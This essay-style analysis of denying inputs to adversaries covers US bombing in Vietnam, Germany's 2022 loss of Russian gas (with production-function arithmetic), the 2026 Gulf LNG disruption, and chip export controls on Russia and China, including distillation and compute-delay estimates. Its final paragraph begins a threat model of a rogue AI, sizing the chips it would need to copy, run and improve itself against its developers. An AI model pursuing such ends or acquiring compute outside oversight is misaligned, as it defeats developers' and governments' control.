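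The Senate staff study of October 1972 found no reliable public data on how far the bombing and mining had reduced supplies, which would help to settle the question. The staff were sceptical of bombing in general and expected North Vietnam to adapt and keep supporting the war, but they thought the North's ability to fight a large conventional war with tanks and heavy artillery "may be considerably reduced". Because it came from critics of the bombing, that judgement lends some support to Pape's distinction.

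North Vietnam won the war in 1975 with another conventional offensive, when American aircraft were no longer attacking its roads. The Americans had trained the South Vietnamese army to fight with plenty of fuel and ammunition, and by then it was short of both after Congress cut its aid.

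## Germany without Russian gas, 2022 onward

In March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, nine economists forecast what would happen to Germany if Russian gas stopped arriving. Germany got about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia, and by the end of August the deliveries had ended. This was input denial even though Germany was not at war, because Russia was using gas to put pressure on countries that supported Ukraine. The cutoff is the best modern test of Olson's argument because the economists made their forecast before anyone knew the result.

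### The forecasts

Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, predicted that an immediate stop in Russian supplies would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 per cent of GDP in the first year. They estimated that Germany would lose half its usual gas, even if other countries sent a little more. Power stations burned close to 20 per cent of the total and could switch to coal, so everyone else would have to absorb a cut equal to about 30 per cent of the country's gas use.

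A detailed model of 40 countries and 30 industries put the loss at only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of national spending. A simpler model, in which gas was much harder to replace, gave 2.2 per cent of GDP. The economists had written the paper in ten days and left out some effects, such as a slump in consumer demand, so they rounded their highest figure up to 3 per cent.

German industry expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked in a newspaper interview, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on a television talk show that it was "irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work. The head of an industry-funded institute warned that up to three million more people could become unemployed. The economist Tom Krebs, in a study that the trade union federation paid for, estimated that Germany could lose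 12 per cent of its output.

*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) later compared these predictions with the outcome. Moll and Schularick had helped write the original forecast, so they were assessing their own work. The paper attributes much of the pessimism to lobbying by companies that had bet on cheap Russian gas, and to studies commissioned by interest groups. But Germany's central bank, which had no such stake in the answer, also expected a loss of 5.1 per cent, much worse than Bachmann and colleagues had forecast.

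The pessimists mainly feared a cascade. Without gas there would be less glass, which would mean fewer bottles and therefore less medicine, and eventually hospitals would suffer. The pessimists were in effect assuming Leontief's fixed proportions, where one input cannot replace another.

### What it costs to lose part of a small input

Bachmann and colleagues used a standard formula to show how much depends on that assumption. It is called a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, and it relates an economy's output to its inputs. If only one input becomes scarce and the others stay fully employed, the formula can be written as

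Y = (a·q^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − a)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output as a fraction of its normal level, q is the fraction of the scarce input's normal supply that remains, a is that input's normal share of the value of output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution.

Suppose the input is worth 4 per cent of output, the figure Bachmann and colleagues used for oil, gas and coal together, and supply falls by 10 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.04, the first exponent is −24, and 0.9 to the power −24 is about 12.5. Multiplying by 0.04 and adding 0.96 gives 1.46. Raising that to the power −1/24 gives 0.984, so output falls by 1.6 per cent. When the elasticity is 1, the formula reduces to Y = q^a and output falls by 0.4 per cent. When it is zero, output falls by the same 10 per cent as supply.

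The table gives the loss of output for deeper cuts.

| Cut in supply | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.04 | Elasticity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% | 20% |
| 30% | 1.4% | 7.2% | 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 29% | 43% | 50% |

Moderate supply cuts do little damage even when the input is very hard to replace, but deep cuts do much more. At an elasticity of 0.04, losing the first 10 per cent of supply reduces output by 1.6 per cent, while deepening the cut from 20 to 30 per cent reduces it by another 11 points. The economy behaves roughly as if it could lose 12 or 13 per cent of supply without harm, after which output falls slightly faster than supply. This resembles the denial threshold, except that the damage begins gradually. A country that gets through a moderate shortage easily therefore can't assume it would survive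 one twice as deep.

An elasticity of 0.04 was meant as a worst case. Most of the short-run estimates that Bachmann and colleagues reviewed for gas and energy lie between 0.15 and 0.25. They also suggest checking what share of its income the country would end up spending on the scarce good. At 0.04, a 10 per cent cut would raise spending on energy from 4 per cent of output to about a third, and a 30 per cent cut would raise it to more than 99 per cent. These shares are implausible, so the 20 per cent loss in the table illustrates the formula and is not a realistic forecast for Germany. However, the formula keeps the elasticity constant however deep the cut, whereas real users make the easiest replacements first and find further ones harder.

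### What happened

In June 2022 Russia cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, its main pipeline to Germany, to 40 per cent of normal. It later reduced the flow to about 20 per cent, then stopped it on 31 August. Underwater explosions wrecked the pipeline four weeks later. Moll and colleagues compared gas use from July 2022 to March 2023 with the average for the same months of 2019 to 2021.

| User | Before, terawatt-hours | July 2022 – March 2023 | Change |
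|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 373 | 276 | −26% |
| Households and small businesses | 339 | 281 | −17% |
| Power stations | 87 | 85 | −2% |
| Total | 799 | 642 | −20% |

The lost Russian gas equalled 41 per cent of Germany's earlier consumption. Extra imports from other countries equalled 33 per cent, replacing about four fifths of the lost gas. Norway supplied nearly half of the extra gas through its pipelines. Most of the rest was liquefied natural gas (LNG), which travels by ship. Germany had no terminal for unloading LNG until December 2022, so most of it came through ports in Belgium, the Netherlands and France. Germany also put more gas than usual into storage, using some of the gas it had saved.

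This leakage was huge compared with that in the wartime blockades. Russia could close its own pipelines but not Norway's. It also helped Germany that gas use fell by 18 per cent across the European Union, including in countries that had bought little from Russia. In a comment published with Moll and colleagues' paper, the economist James Hamilton points out that Germany had been passing much of its gas on to other countries. Its monthly pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres, but its exports fell too, so its net imports fell by only about 2 billion. Hamilton considers this sharing of the burden the main reason the damage was small.

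The remaining 20 per cent was a real cut in gas use, and Germans made it largely where gas mattered less. Households turned down the heating or heated fewer rooms. Industry made less of the products that needed the most gas. Output in energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals, paper and basic metals, fell by nearly 20 per cent from early 2022, while output in the rest of industry declined only slightly. The energy-intensive industries made up about 16 per cent of industrial production, so their losses reduced the total by roughly 3 per cent. If output had fallen in proportion to gas use throughout industry, total production would have fallen by 26 per cent. In the Netherlands, industrial gas use fell by almost 30 per cent, yet manufacturing output rose.

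German GDP grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022. It shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then hardly changed for most of 2023. The forecasts described the loss compared with a Germany that still had Russian gas, which nobody can observe, so these figures can't show whether the loss was 1 per cent or 3 per cent. They do rule out a loss of 12 per cent, because GDP would then have had to grow by about that much if the gas had kept flowing.

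Bachmann and colleagues reached roughly the right answer with some wrong inputs. They expected far too little extra gas from abroad. They also expected power stations to switch to coal, which hardly happened, because French nuclear reactors had maintenance problems and a drought reduced hydroelectric power. The two errors partly cancelled out, and users had to absorb a cut of 20 per cent instead of 30.

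The size of the cut matters for judging Krebs. Gas was worth only about 1 per cent of German output. With that share and an elasticity of 0.05, the formula gives a loss of 2.7 per cent for a 20 per cent cut. For a 30 per cent cut it gives 11 per cent, which is close to Krebs's figure. A mild outcome after the smaller cut therefore doesn't by itself prove that the larger one would have been mild.

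Prices provide better evidence. Gas rose from about 1 per cent of national spending to a peak of about 4 per cent while consumption fell by a fifth, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.14. At that value, even a 30 per cent cut in gas would have reduced output by little more than 1 per cent. The estimate is rough because it uses peak prices, which many households never paid, and because weather and public appeals also affected consumption. But output would have collapsed only if the elasticity were far lower.

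The threat of a cut may have done more for Russia than the cut itself. Germany decided against its own embargo in the spring of 2022 because its leaders feared the economic consequences. Moll and colleagues add that the same fear was widely thought to have made Germany more hesitant about helping Ukraine.

### Why an economy adapts more easily than a factory

Many of the executives who saw no way to replace gas were probably right about their own plants, but they were wrong to assume that the same was true of the country as a whole.

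In a simple example, ten factories each make goods worth €100. Nine of them need one unit of gas each, and the tenth needs eleven. Any factory that uses less gas makes proportionately less. If supply falls from 20 units to 10 and every factory takes an equal percentage cut, total output halves. If the tenth factory instead gives up ten units and the others carry on as before, output falls by only 9 per cent. The economy as a whole therefore has an elasticity above zero, even though each factory's is zero. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that a large enough variety of such firms can add up to an economy with an elasticity of 1.

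The nine factories can carry on only if they don't need the tenth one's product or can buy it elsewhere. In Germany they often could. A study that Moll and colleagues cite found that 300 products accounted for about 90 per cent of German industry's gas use, and that most of them were widely traded. BASF cut production of ammonia, which takes a great deal of gas to make, at its main site in Ludwigshafen. It made more at its plants abroad, including in the United States, where gas was cheaper, and bought some from other producers. Importing ammonia was in effect importing the gas needed to make it. Within months of Brudermüller's warning, BASF told investors that Ludwigshafen could keep running on half its maximum gas supply.

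The 2022 case applies mainly to countries that can still trade. In 1944 Germany was under blockade and could not replace its lost nitrogen with ammonia from America.

Time also helped, because German firms could convert equipment such as glass furnaces from gas to fuel oil within months, though not overnight. Tarek Hassan, another economist who commented on the paper, searched transcripts of calls in which German executives briefed investors in the second half of 2022. Of the remarks about coping with the shortage, 30 per cent were about switching to other fuels, 25 per cent about using less gas and 23 per cent about finding other suppliers. Executives have reasons to reassure investors, just as they had reasons to alarm politicians, but the plans they described fit the gas statistics.

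High prices caused much of the reallocation of gas in Germany. Many European governments capped the price, which weakened the incentive to use less. Germany instead gave each household a credit based on its past use. If the price rose from 5 cents to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill for a household that normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would rise from €500 to €2,500. The government paid the difference between 25 cents and 12 cents on 80 per cent of past use, a credit of €1,040. Because the credit didn't depend on current use, the household would still save 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour it did without, compared with 12 cents under a price cap at that level.

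### What the critics got right

GDP measures what a country produces, so it can hold up while people get poorer. Germany produces hardly any gas, so when the price rose, more of what Germans earned went to foreign suppliers. Real wages fell by about 4 per cent in 2022, partly because of energy prices. A prediction of a painful fall in living standards would have been more accurate than one might conclude from GDP alone.

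The models also left out falling demand, which is part of what makes a recession. Hamilton notes that the simple formula holds labour and capital constant, so it rules out mass unemployment by assumption. In past oil crises, much of the harm came when people who were paying more for petrol stopped buying cars. Moll and colleagues accept that omitting this effect was probably the biggest gap in their analysis. They think it was smaller this time because gas is a smaller expense than oil and because heating bills rise more slowly than petrol prices.

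The economy adapted with the help of government aid. In the autumn of 2022 the federal government authorised up to €200 billion of borrowing for energy relief, about 5 per cent of a year's GDP, although it ended up spending much less. The borrowing moved part of the cost onto future taxpayers. The aid doesn't discredit the forecast, since Bachmann and colleagues had said their estimate depended on governments and central banks supporting demand.

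Energy-intensive production in Germany had still not recovered by 2025. German GDP fell by 0.9 per cent in 2023 and 0.5 per cent in 2024, according to revised figures published in 2025, though at first it had seemed only to stagnate. Expensive energy contributed, but so did higher interest rates and weak exports, and German output had been close to stagnant since 2019. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of gas from the other causes. According to the IEA's *The unfolding LNG wave is expected to drive stronger gas demand growth*, Russian pipeline deliveries to the European Union fell by 90 per cent between 2021 and 2025, and the Union has agreed to end all imports of Russian gas by November 2027.

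Mild weather explains little of how Germany coped without Russian gas, though it is a popular explanation. After allowing for the long-term warming trend, Moll and colleagues estimate that slightly higher temperatures saved 18 terawatt-hours of gas in 2022, about an eighth of the total saving. In December, which was colder than usual, Germans used 13 per cent less gas than they normally would at such temperatures.

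Critics also argued that Germany survived only because it went on buying Russian gas until August. It could probably have managed without those extra months of gas, though with much less room for bad luck. Germany took in about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas from April to August, and had about 160 in storage at the end of the winter. If deliveries had stopped on 1 April, it would still have had about 60 left, a quarter of its storage capacity. This assumes the same consumption, although an earlier stop would have raised prices and made people save more. But a year as cold as 2021 would have added about 61 terawatt-hours to demand, which together with an early cut-off would have left the stores practically empty unless Germans had found further savings.

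### The loss of Gulf gas in 2026

Germany got through 2022 partly by outbidding other countries for LNG. In 2026 a much larger group of buyers lost supplies at once. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February practically closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The International Energy Agency's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026) estimates that almost 20 per cent of the world's LNG had passed through the strait.

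An attack in March also damaged Qatar's main export plant at Ras Laffan. Ships began to return after an interim peace agreement in June, but gas recovered more slowly than oil. In late September, *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (The National, 2026) reported that deliveries to important Asian and European buyers would remain suspended into November and early December. Qatari exports were still far below normal in October, according to *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

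New LNG plants, mainly in North America and Africa, made up much of the loss. Open Magazine's *Strait of Hormuz crisis*, citing an IEA review published in November, reports that shipments from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were more than 60 billion cubic metres lower between March and October than a year earlier. World LNG production fell by only about 20 billion cubic metres. The global cut was therefore small, at less than 1 per cent of all the gas the world uses in eight months.

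The fall in LNG imports in the first half of 2026 was much deeper for some importers than for others. Down To Earth's *Global gas demand hits record 4202 bcm in 2025* reports that Asia bore more than 80 per cent of it. Power companies there burned coal instead of gas, a relatively cheap substitution. Energy-intensive factories slowed down, as they had in Germany, and fertiliser plants in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan cut production. In Europe, gas use fell only slightly, mostly in power generation, where more wind and solar power helped reduce demand.

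These figures each cover several months, so they can't show exactly which use fell first. They also combine cuts that users chose with cuts caused by physical damage. The IEA's *Global demand for natural gas expected to contract this year* attributes much of the worldwide fall in gas use in early 2026 to the Middle East itself, where supplies were short and the war had damaged factories.

Fertiliser production is a questionable example of a low-priority use of gas, because the harm from cutting it doesn't appear until the next harvest. This time farmers could not easily replace the lost domestic supply with imports, because a third of the world's traded urea, a common nitrogen fertiliser, also normally passes through the strait, according to Global Issues' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026). The IEA warned that lasting high prices could threaten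 food supplies in the poorest countries, including in Africa. In a market, scarce gas and fertiliser go to the buyers who can pay, who aren't always the people who would be harmed most by losing them.

Buyers also can't all outbid one another. S&P Global reported that the IEA compared the two crises and concluded that competition for limited LNG cargoes may sometimes fail to prevent physical shortages. In its November review, the IEA expected supply over the winter of 2026–27 to be about 9 billion cubic metres lower than a year earlier if the strait began to reopen in January, and about 20 billion lower if the restrictions lasted until the end of March.

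## Chips denied to Russia's arms makers and China's AI developers

In 2022 the United States set out to deny computer chips to Russia's missile makers and China's AI developers. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the missile makers, which use modest numbers of mostly ordinary chips. In October the United States began restricting sales to China of the most advanced chips, which AI developers want because a single training run can occupy thousands of them for weeks. Chips are far easier to smuggle than gas. A suitcase of ordinary chips could supply a missile factory for some time, but a suitcase of AI chips would make little difference to a large Chinese developer.

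### Russian cars and Russian missiles

Russia's car industry ran short of parts almost at once. According to Asia Business Daily's *Russia Launches Cars Without 'Safety Devices' Due to Parts Shortage*, factories made 61 per cent fewer cars in April 2022 than a year earlier, and the prices of some parts rose about sevenfold. In May the government let makers sell cars without airbags or anti-lock brakes. CarAdvice's *Lada Niva production resumes with stripped-back Classic '22 variant* reports that the Niva came back without its German anti-lock brakes and automatic emergency-call system but kept its power steering. Rosstat, the state statistics agency, counted about 450,000 new passenger cars in 2022, two thirds fewer than in 2021.

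Missile production also seemed likely to fall. In August 2022 Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, said that Russia would be unable to replace the weapons it was using up if the West could deny it these components (*Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort*, RUSI, 2022). Two months later US officials announced that Russia's chip imports had fallen by about 70 per cent and that its production of hypersonic missiles had nearly stopped, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2022).

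Production then grew several times over. The earlier figures below come from *A Methodology for Degrading the Arms of the Russian Federation* by Watling and Somerville (2024), who had seen reports to the Russian defence ministry and spoken to Ukrainian intelligence. The 2026 figures are Ukrainian intelligence estimates from *Russia can launch up to 100 ballistic missiles against Ukraine per month* (Romanenko, 2026) and the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's military intelligence reveals Russian missile production figures 'exceeding monthly targets'*.

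| Missiles made per month | Before the invasion | 2023–24 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kh-101 cruise missile | 5 | 35 | 87 (July) |
| Iskander 9M723 ballistic missile | 6 | more than 18 | 55–60 |

Ukraine is asking its allies for more air-defence missiles, so its officials have some reason to stress the threat. Counts of missiles fired offer a rough check on their claims. *How many more missiles does Russia have* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) counts 529 Kh-101s launched at Ukraine between January and 27 August, while Russia's reserve of them fell by perhaps 50. That implies Russia made about 60 a month, below the July figure but still more than ten times the 2021 rate.

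### Stocks, smuggling and a small requirement

The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, used individual transaction records to track Russia's imports. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of goods. "Battlefield goods" are 45 customs categories, including chips and radio equipment, that Western governments consider most important for weapons. "Critical components" are a wider set that also includes car parts. The first row of the table is the paper's pre-war average with the last quarter of 2021 removed.

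| Average monthly imports, $ billion | Battlefield goods | Critical components |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 – February 2022, without the last quarter of 2021 | 0.89 | 2.91 |
| October – December 2021 | 1.59 | 4.31 |
| March – July 2022 | 0.57 | 1.69 |
| August – December 2022 | 1.04 | 2.41 |
| January – October 2023 | 0.93 | 2.29 |

Russian buyers stocked up just before the invasion, buying about $2.1 billion more battlefield goods than usual in the last three months of 2021. The shortfall from March to July 2022 was about $1.6 billion, so the extra purchases alone could have carried them through the worst months if they had chosen the right parts. For the wider group of goods, the extra purchases equalled about two thirds of the shortfall.

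The campaign group B4Ukraine cites a Reuters review of customs records, which found that more than 15,000 shipments of Western electronic components still reached Russia between the invasion and the end of May. Many common chips were not yet under export controls. By August traders had organised new routes, and Russia's imports of battlefield goods were back above their usual level.

These routes ran mainly through China and Hong Kong, which shipped 76 per cent of Russia's battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023. The countries that had imposed controls shipped only 5 per cent, but companies based there had made at least 44 per cent. Russia relied much less on substitutes. Of about 2,800 foreign parts that Ukrainian investigators identified in Russian weapons, 95 per cent came from producers in the sanctioning countries and 4 per cent from China. Some of those weapons must have been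 built before the war, but Ukrainian experts who took them apart saw no clear shift towards Russian or Chinese components. Watling and Somerville did find exceptions, such as refurbished tanks that carried Chinese or Belarusian thermal sights instead of the earlier French ones. The replacements were worse but good enough.

Stocks of finished missiles explain little of Russia's endurance. A Ukrainian weapons researcher quoted in Odessa Journal's *Up to 90% of Russian military microelectronics come from foreign suppliers* said that the Kh-101s hitting Ukraine had left the factory only a few weeks earlier. Stocks of parts can't fully explain it either, since Long War Journal's *Estimating Russia's Kh-101 Production Capacity* (2022) reports that Russia had bought some of the Western components in its weapons that year.

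The import figures are in dollars, so they overstate how much Russia received if it was paying more for each part. The Russian defence ministry put the rise in microelectronics prices at 30 per cent. If the prices of all battlefield goods had risen by that much, the quantity arriving in 2023 would have been about a fifth below the usual level. The KSE paper gives a ten-month total of $8.77 billion for 2023, which is slightly less per month than the average in the table.

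A one-fifth drop in chip imports would hardly have mattered to Russia's missile makers, because they needed only a small share of the total, much like the armies in Korea and Vietnam. The Ukrainian government estimated that Russia could make about 115 missiles a month at the end of 2023. If each contained $100,000 worth of imported chips, which is probably far too much, Russia would have needed $11.5 million worth a month for missiles. It was importing about $206 million worth of semiconductors a month, so on these assumptions the denial threshold was about 94 per cent.

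That number is too high for some parts. A missile's guidance system may need a particular programmable chip that only a few American companies make, and other imported semiconductors can't replace it. Drones, radios and aircraft also use some of the same supplies. But an embargo that let even a tenth of the trade through would probably have left the missile factories running.

### Did Russia take the chips from its car makers?

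Russia made fewer cars and more missiles, but this probably wasn't reallocation in the strict sense, because the brake controllers missing from Ladas did not end up in missiles. Large foreign companies such as Renault left Russia openly and took their supply chains with them. A brake system designed for one car is also harder to buy from a trader in Hong Kong than an ordinary chip. The government decided that Russians could drive less safe cars, so it did not have to find those parts.

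Better evidence comes from inside the arms industry. RUSI's *Russian Military Objectives and Capacity in Ukraine Through 2024* found that, despite extra spending, Russia had stabilised its supply of Western components for weapons but not expanded it. Missile output was rising steeply then, so missile makers must have been using a larger share of those components or drawing on stocks.

A clearer case came in 2026, when Vadym Skibitskyi, the deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said that Russia had stopped making the Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile, in April and was using the rocket fuel for other ballistic missiles. It had also suspended the Kh-32 cruise missile and moved its components and funds to types it considered more effective. The Kinzhal was missing its targets by 30 metres or more, while a good missile should land within seven. Russia was giving up its less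 effective missiles to make more of the better ones, although fuel seems to have been scarce as well as electronics.

The controls did hinder Russia's arms makers. According to Militarnyi's *Strikes Against the Military Industry and Sanctions Derail Russia's Plans*, Russia missed its targets for Iskander missiles in 2024 and 2025, though Ukrainian attacks on the factories were partly responsible. Chatham House's *Russia's struggle to modernize its military industry* (2025) describes an industry that has trouble building anything new and relies on Soviet-era designs. Skibitskyi attributed some of the growth in missile output to simpler quality checks, which may cause more missiles to fail.

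Enforcement often came too late to stop deliveries. In April 2022 Western governments sanctioned Vladimir Yevtushenkov, the owner of Sistema, a conglomerate that makes radars and drones. According to Watling and Somerville, Sistema kept buying in Europe through front companies in several countries. British officials received the details in early 2023 and broke up some of the schemes. Both the officials and the Russians were pleased, because the Russians had been getting what they needed for almost a year and moved on to new companies. Russian planners had expected the authorities to discover the schemes eventually, and counted one as a failure only if it collapsed before the goods arrived.

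### The controls on China

The American rules of October 2022 set limits on the processing speed of chips sold to China and on how fast they exchange data with other chips. A chip that exceeded both limits needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which kept their full processing speed but had slower connections. A year later the Commerce Department rewrote the limits to cover these chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was poor for training models because it has about 15 per cent of the processing speed of Nvidia's H100, but quite good for running them for users because its access to memory is slightly faster.

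In December 2024 the department restricted the fast memory that AI chips require. It stopped sales of the H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue, but the most advanced chips stayed banned.

The bans covered exporting chips but not renting them. A Chinese company could legally train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia by sending its data there. The Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and certain other countries must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand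 and Brazil require additional licences. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get these licences, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule is a few weeks old, so nobody can yet know its effect.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, drew attention the same week. Johnson cites reports that its deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion, more than Russia spent on all its battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023. Only some of the chips may have reached China, and Megaspeed also rented out computing in South-East Asia. But smuggling on a scale that matters to AI developers involves enough money and equipment for investigators to notice, even if they took years to act in this case.

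### How a shortage of compute becomes a delay

A missile maker needs a certain number of chips and has no use for more, whereas an AI developer can always use more compute to train a better model or serve more customers. The developer therefore has no fixed critical requirement, and there is no clear level below which supply must be held to stop it. Any cut sets the developer back, but mainly by delaying it, because the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling as methods improve, and the supply of chips keeps growing.

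A simple formula gives an idea of how much. Let "effective compute" mean the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods running on it. If it grows by a factor g each year for everyone, a developer with 1/k of the leader's effective compute reaches each level later by

delay in years = log k / log g

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer with half as much as the leader is about four months behind. A developer with a fifth as much is about eight months behind, one with a tenth is a year behind, and one with a hundredth is two years behind. So even a very successful embargo that left Chinese developers with a tenth of the compute American developers have would put them only a year behind, and the delay would last only as long as the embargo. These estimates assume that both sides have equal talent and data and learn new methods at the same time.

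### What Chinese companies gave up

Chinese executives have said that chips are their main constraint. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In February 2025, after its R1 model became famous, DeepSeek briefly stopped letting business customers buy more credit because it was short of servers.

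The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Chinese officials had begun to intervene in who received the scarce chips made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and were giving priority to Huawei, which designs the leading Chinese AI chips. That month Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, told investors that it was keeping scarce chips for its own services, which held back its business of renting out computing power.

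Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that serving customers took most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could spend a great deal of its own on research for the next generation of models. If the aim is to catch up with the United States, Alibaba was giving most of its compute to the low-priority use and too little to the critical one. But Alibaba is a business, and may well regard serving paying customers as the critical use. The Chinese government might see it differently, and in an emergency it could order companies to switch the chips that answer users' questions to training. Those chips are therefore a reserve that Chinese developers have so far hardly used.

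One delayed release is fairly directly linked to the chip shortage. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which the Chinese authorities had encouraged it to adopt. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to serve users, which sensibly reserved the scarcer chips for the harder job. American developers also postpone models, for many reasons, so a late release alone is weak evidence of a shortage.

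### More efficient training and Chinese chips

DeepSeek is the best-documented example of a company making do with less compute. According to its December 2024 technical report, it trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 H800s, using 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours on the better H100 to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a model of broadly similar ability released five months earlier.

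The saving had several sources. V3 has 671 billion parameters, a model's adjustable numbers, but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text it processes. Its engineers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. They also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage traffic between chips. This partly made up for the slow connections Nvidia built in to satisfy the American rules.

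DeepSeek's well-known cost of $5.6 million is those chip-hours priced at $2 each, and leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use them too. A more efficient method lets a developer reach a given level of capability sooner, but it narrows the gap with the leaders only if they don't adopt it.

Huawei's AI chips are a more literal substitute. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in April 2025 that each one had about a third of the performance of Nvidia's best chip. Huawei compensated by linking 384 of them into one system, which outperformed Nvidia's 72-chip system but used about four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, but the system also needs five times as many chips, and the factories that make them are themselves under export controls. The substitution may also depend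 partly on leakage, since in 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, inside one of Huawei's AI chips.

### Distillation

Developers can also save compute through distillation, in which they put questions to someone else's strong "teacher" model and train a weaker "student" on the answers. The teacher's owner has already paid for the huge training run behind those answers. A former Alibaba engineer quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, saw the appeal of reusing the answer to one expensive query.

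The amounts of data can be small. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to organise such teams.

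Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer. If distillation explains the progress, American officials can defend the chip controls as basically sound and ask for tighter rules on access to models. Chinese developers would prefer credit for their own ideas.

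The published evidence fits the more modest view somewhat better. The papers describe adding particular skills to models that developers had already trained, and that initial training takes a great deal of compute. DeepSeek's savings on V3 came largely from its design and engineering, which nobody could copy from a chatbot's answers. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, which they would have little reason to do if those models were just poor copies of American ones. However, companies accused of breaking a supplier's terms are unlikely to publish the details, so the papers may show only the more innocent part of the practice.

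Distillation can't make a developer's model better than the one it learns from, at least in the skills it copies. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Developers also need to be able to question a model to distil it, and American companies can block accounts or hold back their strongest models.

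### Measuring the controls by delay

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones in ability by an average of seven months since 2023. The best Chinese models are still some months behind in late 2026.

The controls caused only part of the seven-month lag, because American companies also had a head start and far more money to spend. Effective compute is growing tenfold a year, so a developer seven months behind has about a quarter of the leader's effective compute. If Chinese developers would have had half as much as the leader without the controls, they would have been nearly four months behind anyway, and the controls would account for a little over three months. Nobody knows what the true fraction would have been. The Chinese government also caused some of the shortage when it discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, partly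 to create demand for Chinese chips.

The statements from Liang, Lin and Tencent are good evidence that compute was scarce, and the controls are the obvious reason. There is much weaker evidence that this scarcity delayed Chinese models by any particular number of months. The rules also changed almost every year, and each change gave buyers reason to stock up, so there has been no long period of steady denial to study.

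It is still fairer to judge the controls on China by how long they delay its AI developers than by whether they stop them, because American officials describe the aim as keeping a lead. A delay of a few months may matter a lot if the leader uses the time, and it creates a larger gap in ability when progress is fast. But the controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy chips from Huawei, so later controls may delay them less.

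Russia's case calls for a different measure, since a missile that arrives three months late does as much damage as one that arrives on time. Watling and Somerville complain that officials judged each proposed action by whether it would stop weapons from reaching the front, and were slow to approve many actions that might together have made a difference. They suggest measuring how many weapons Russia makes, how reliable they are and what they cost. By those measures, the controls had some effect, mainly on prices and perhaps on quality, but they did not prevent a large increase in weapons production.

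Measuring the effect of chip controls in months of delay also leaves out how widely a country can use a model once it has one. A company that catches up through distillation needs fewer chips for training, but it still needs chips for every customer it serves and every AI agent it runs. Two countries could have equally good models while one had enough chips to run ten times as many copies.

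## What a rogue AI would need, and how much of it exists

The number of copies that a supply of chips can run also matters for a rogue AI, an AI system that pursues its own ends against the will of its developers and of governments. A rogue AI would need only computing hardware and the electricity to run it, so its direct needs are narrower than any country's, but they could still be very large, depending on its aim. It could store a copy of itself on a hard disk. To run copies, it would need at least about a dozen AI chips. To improve itself as fast as a leading laboratory improves its models, it would need millions of them.

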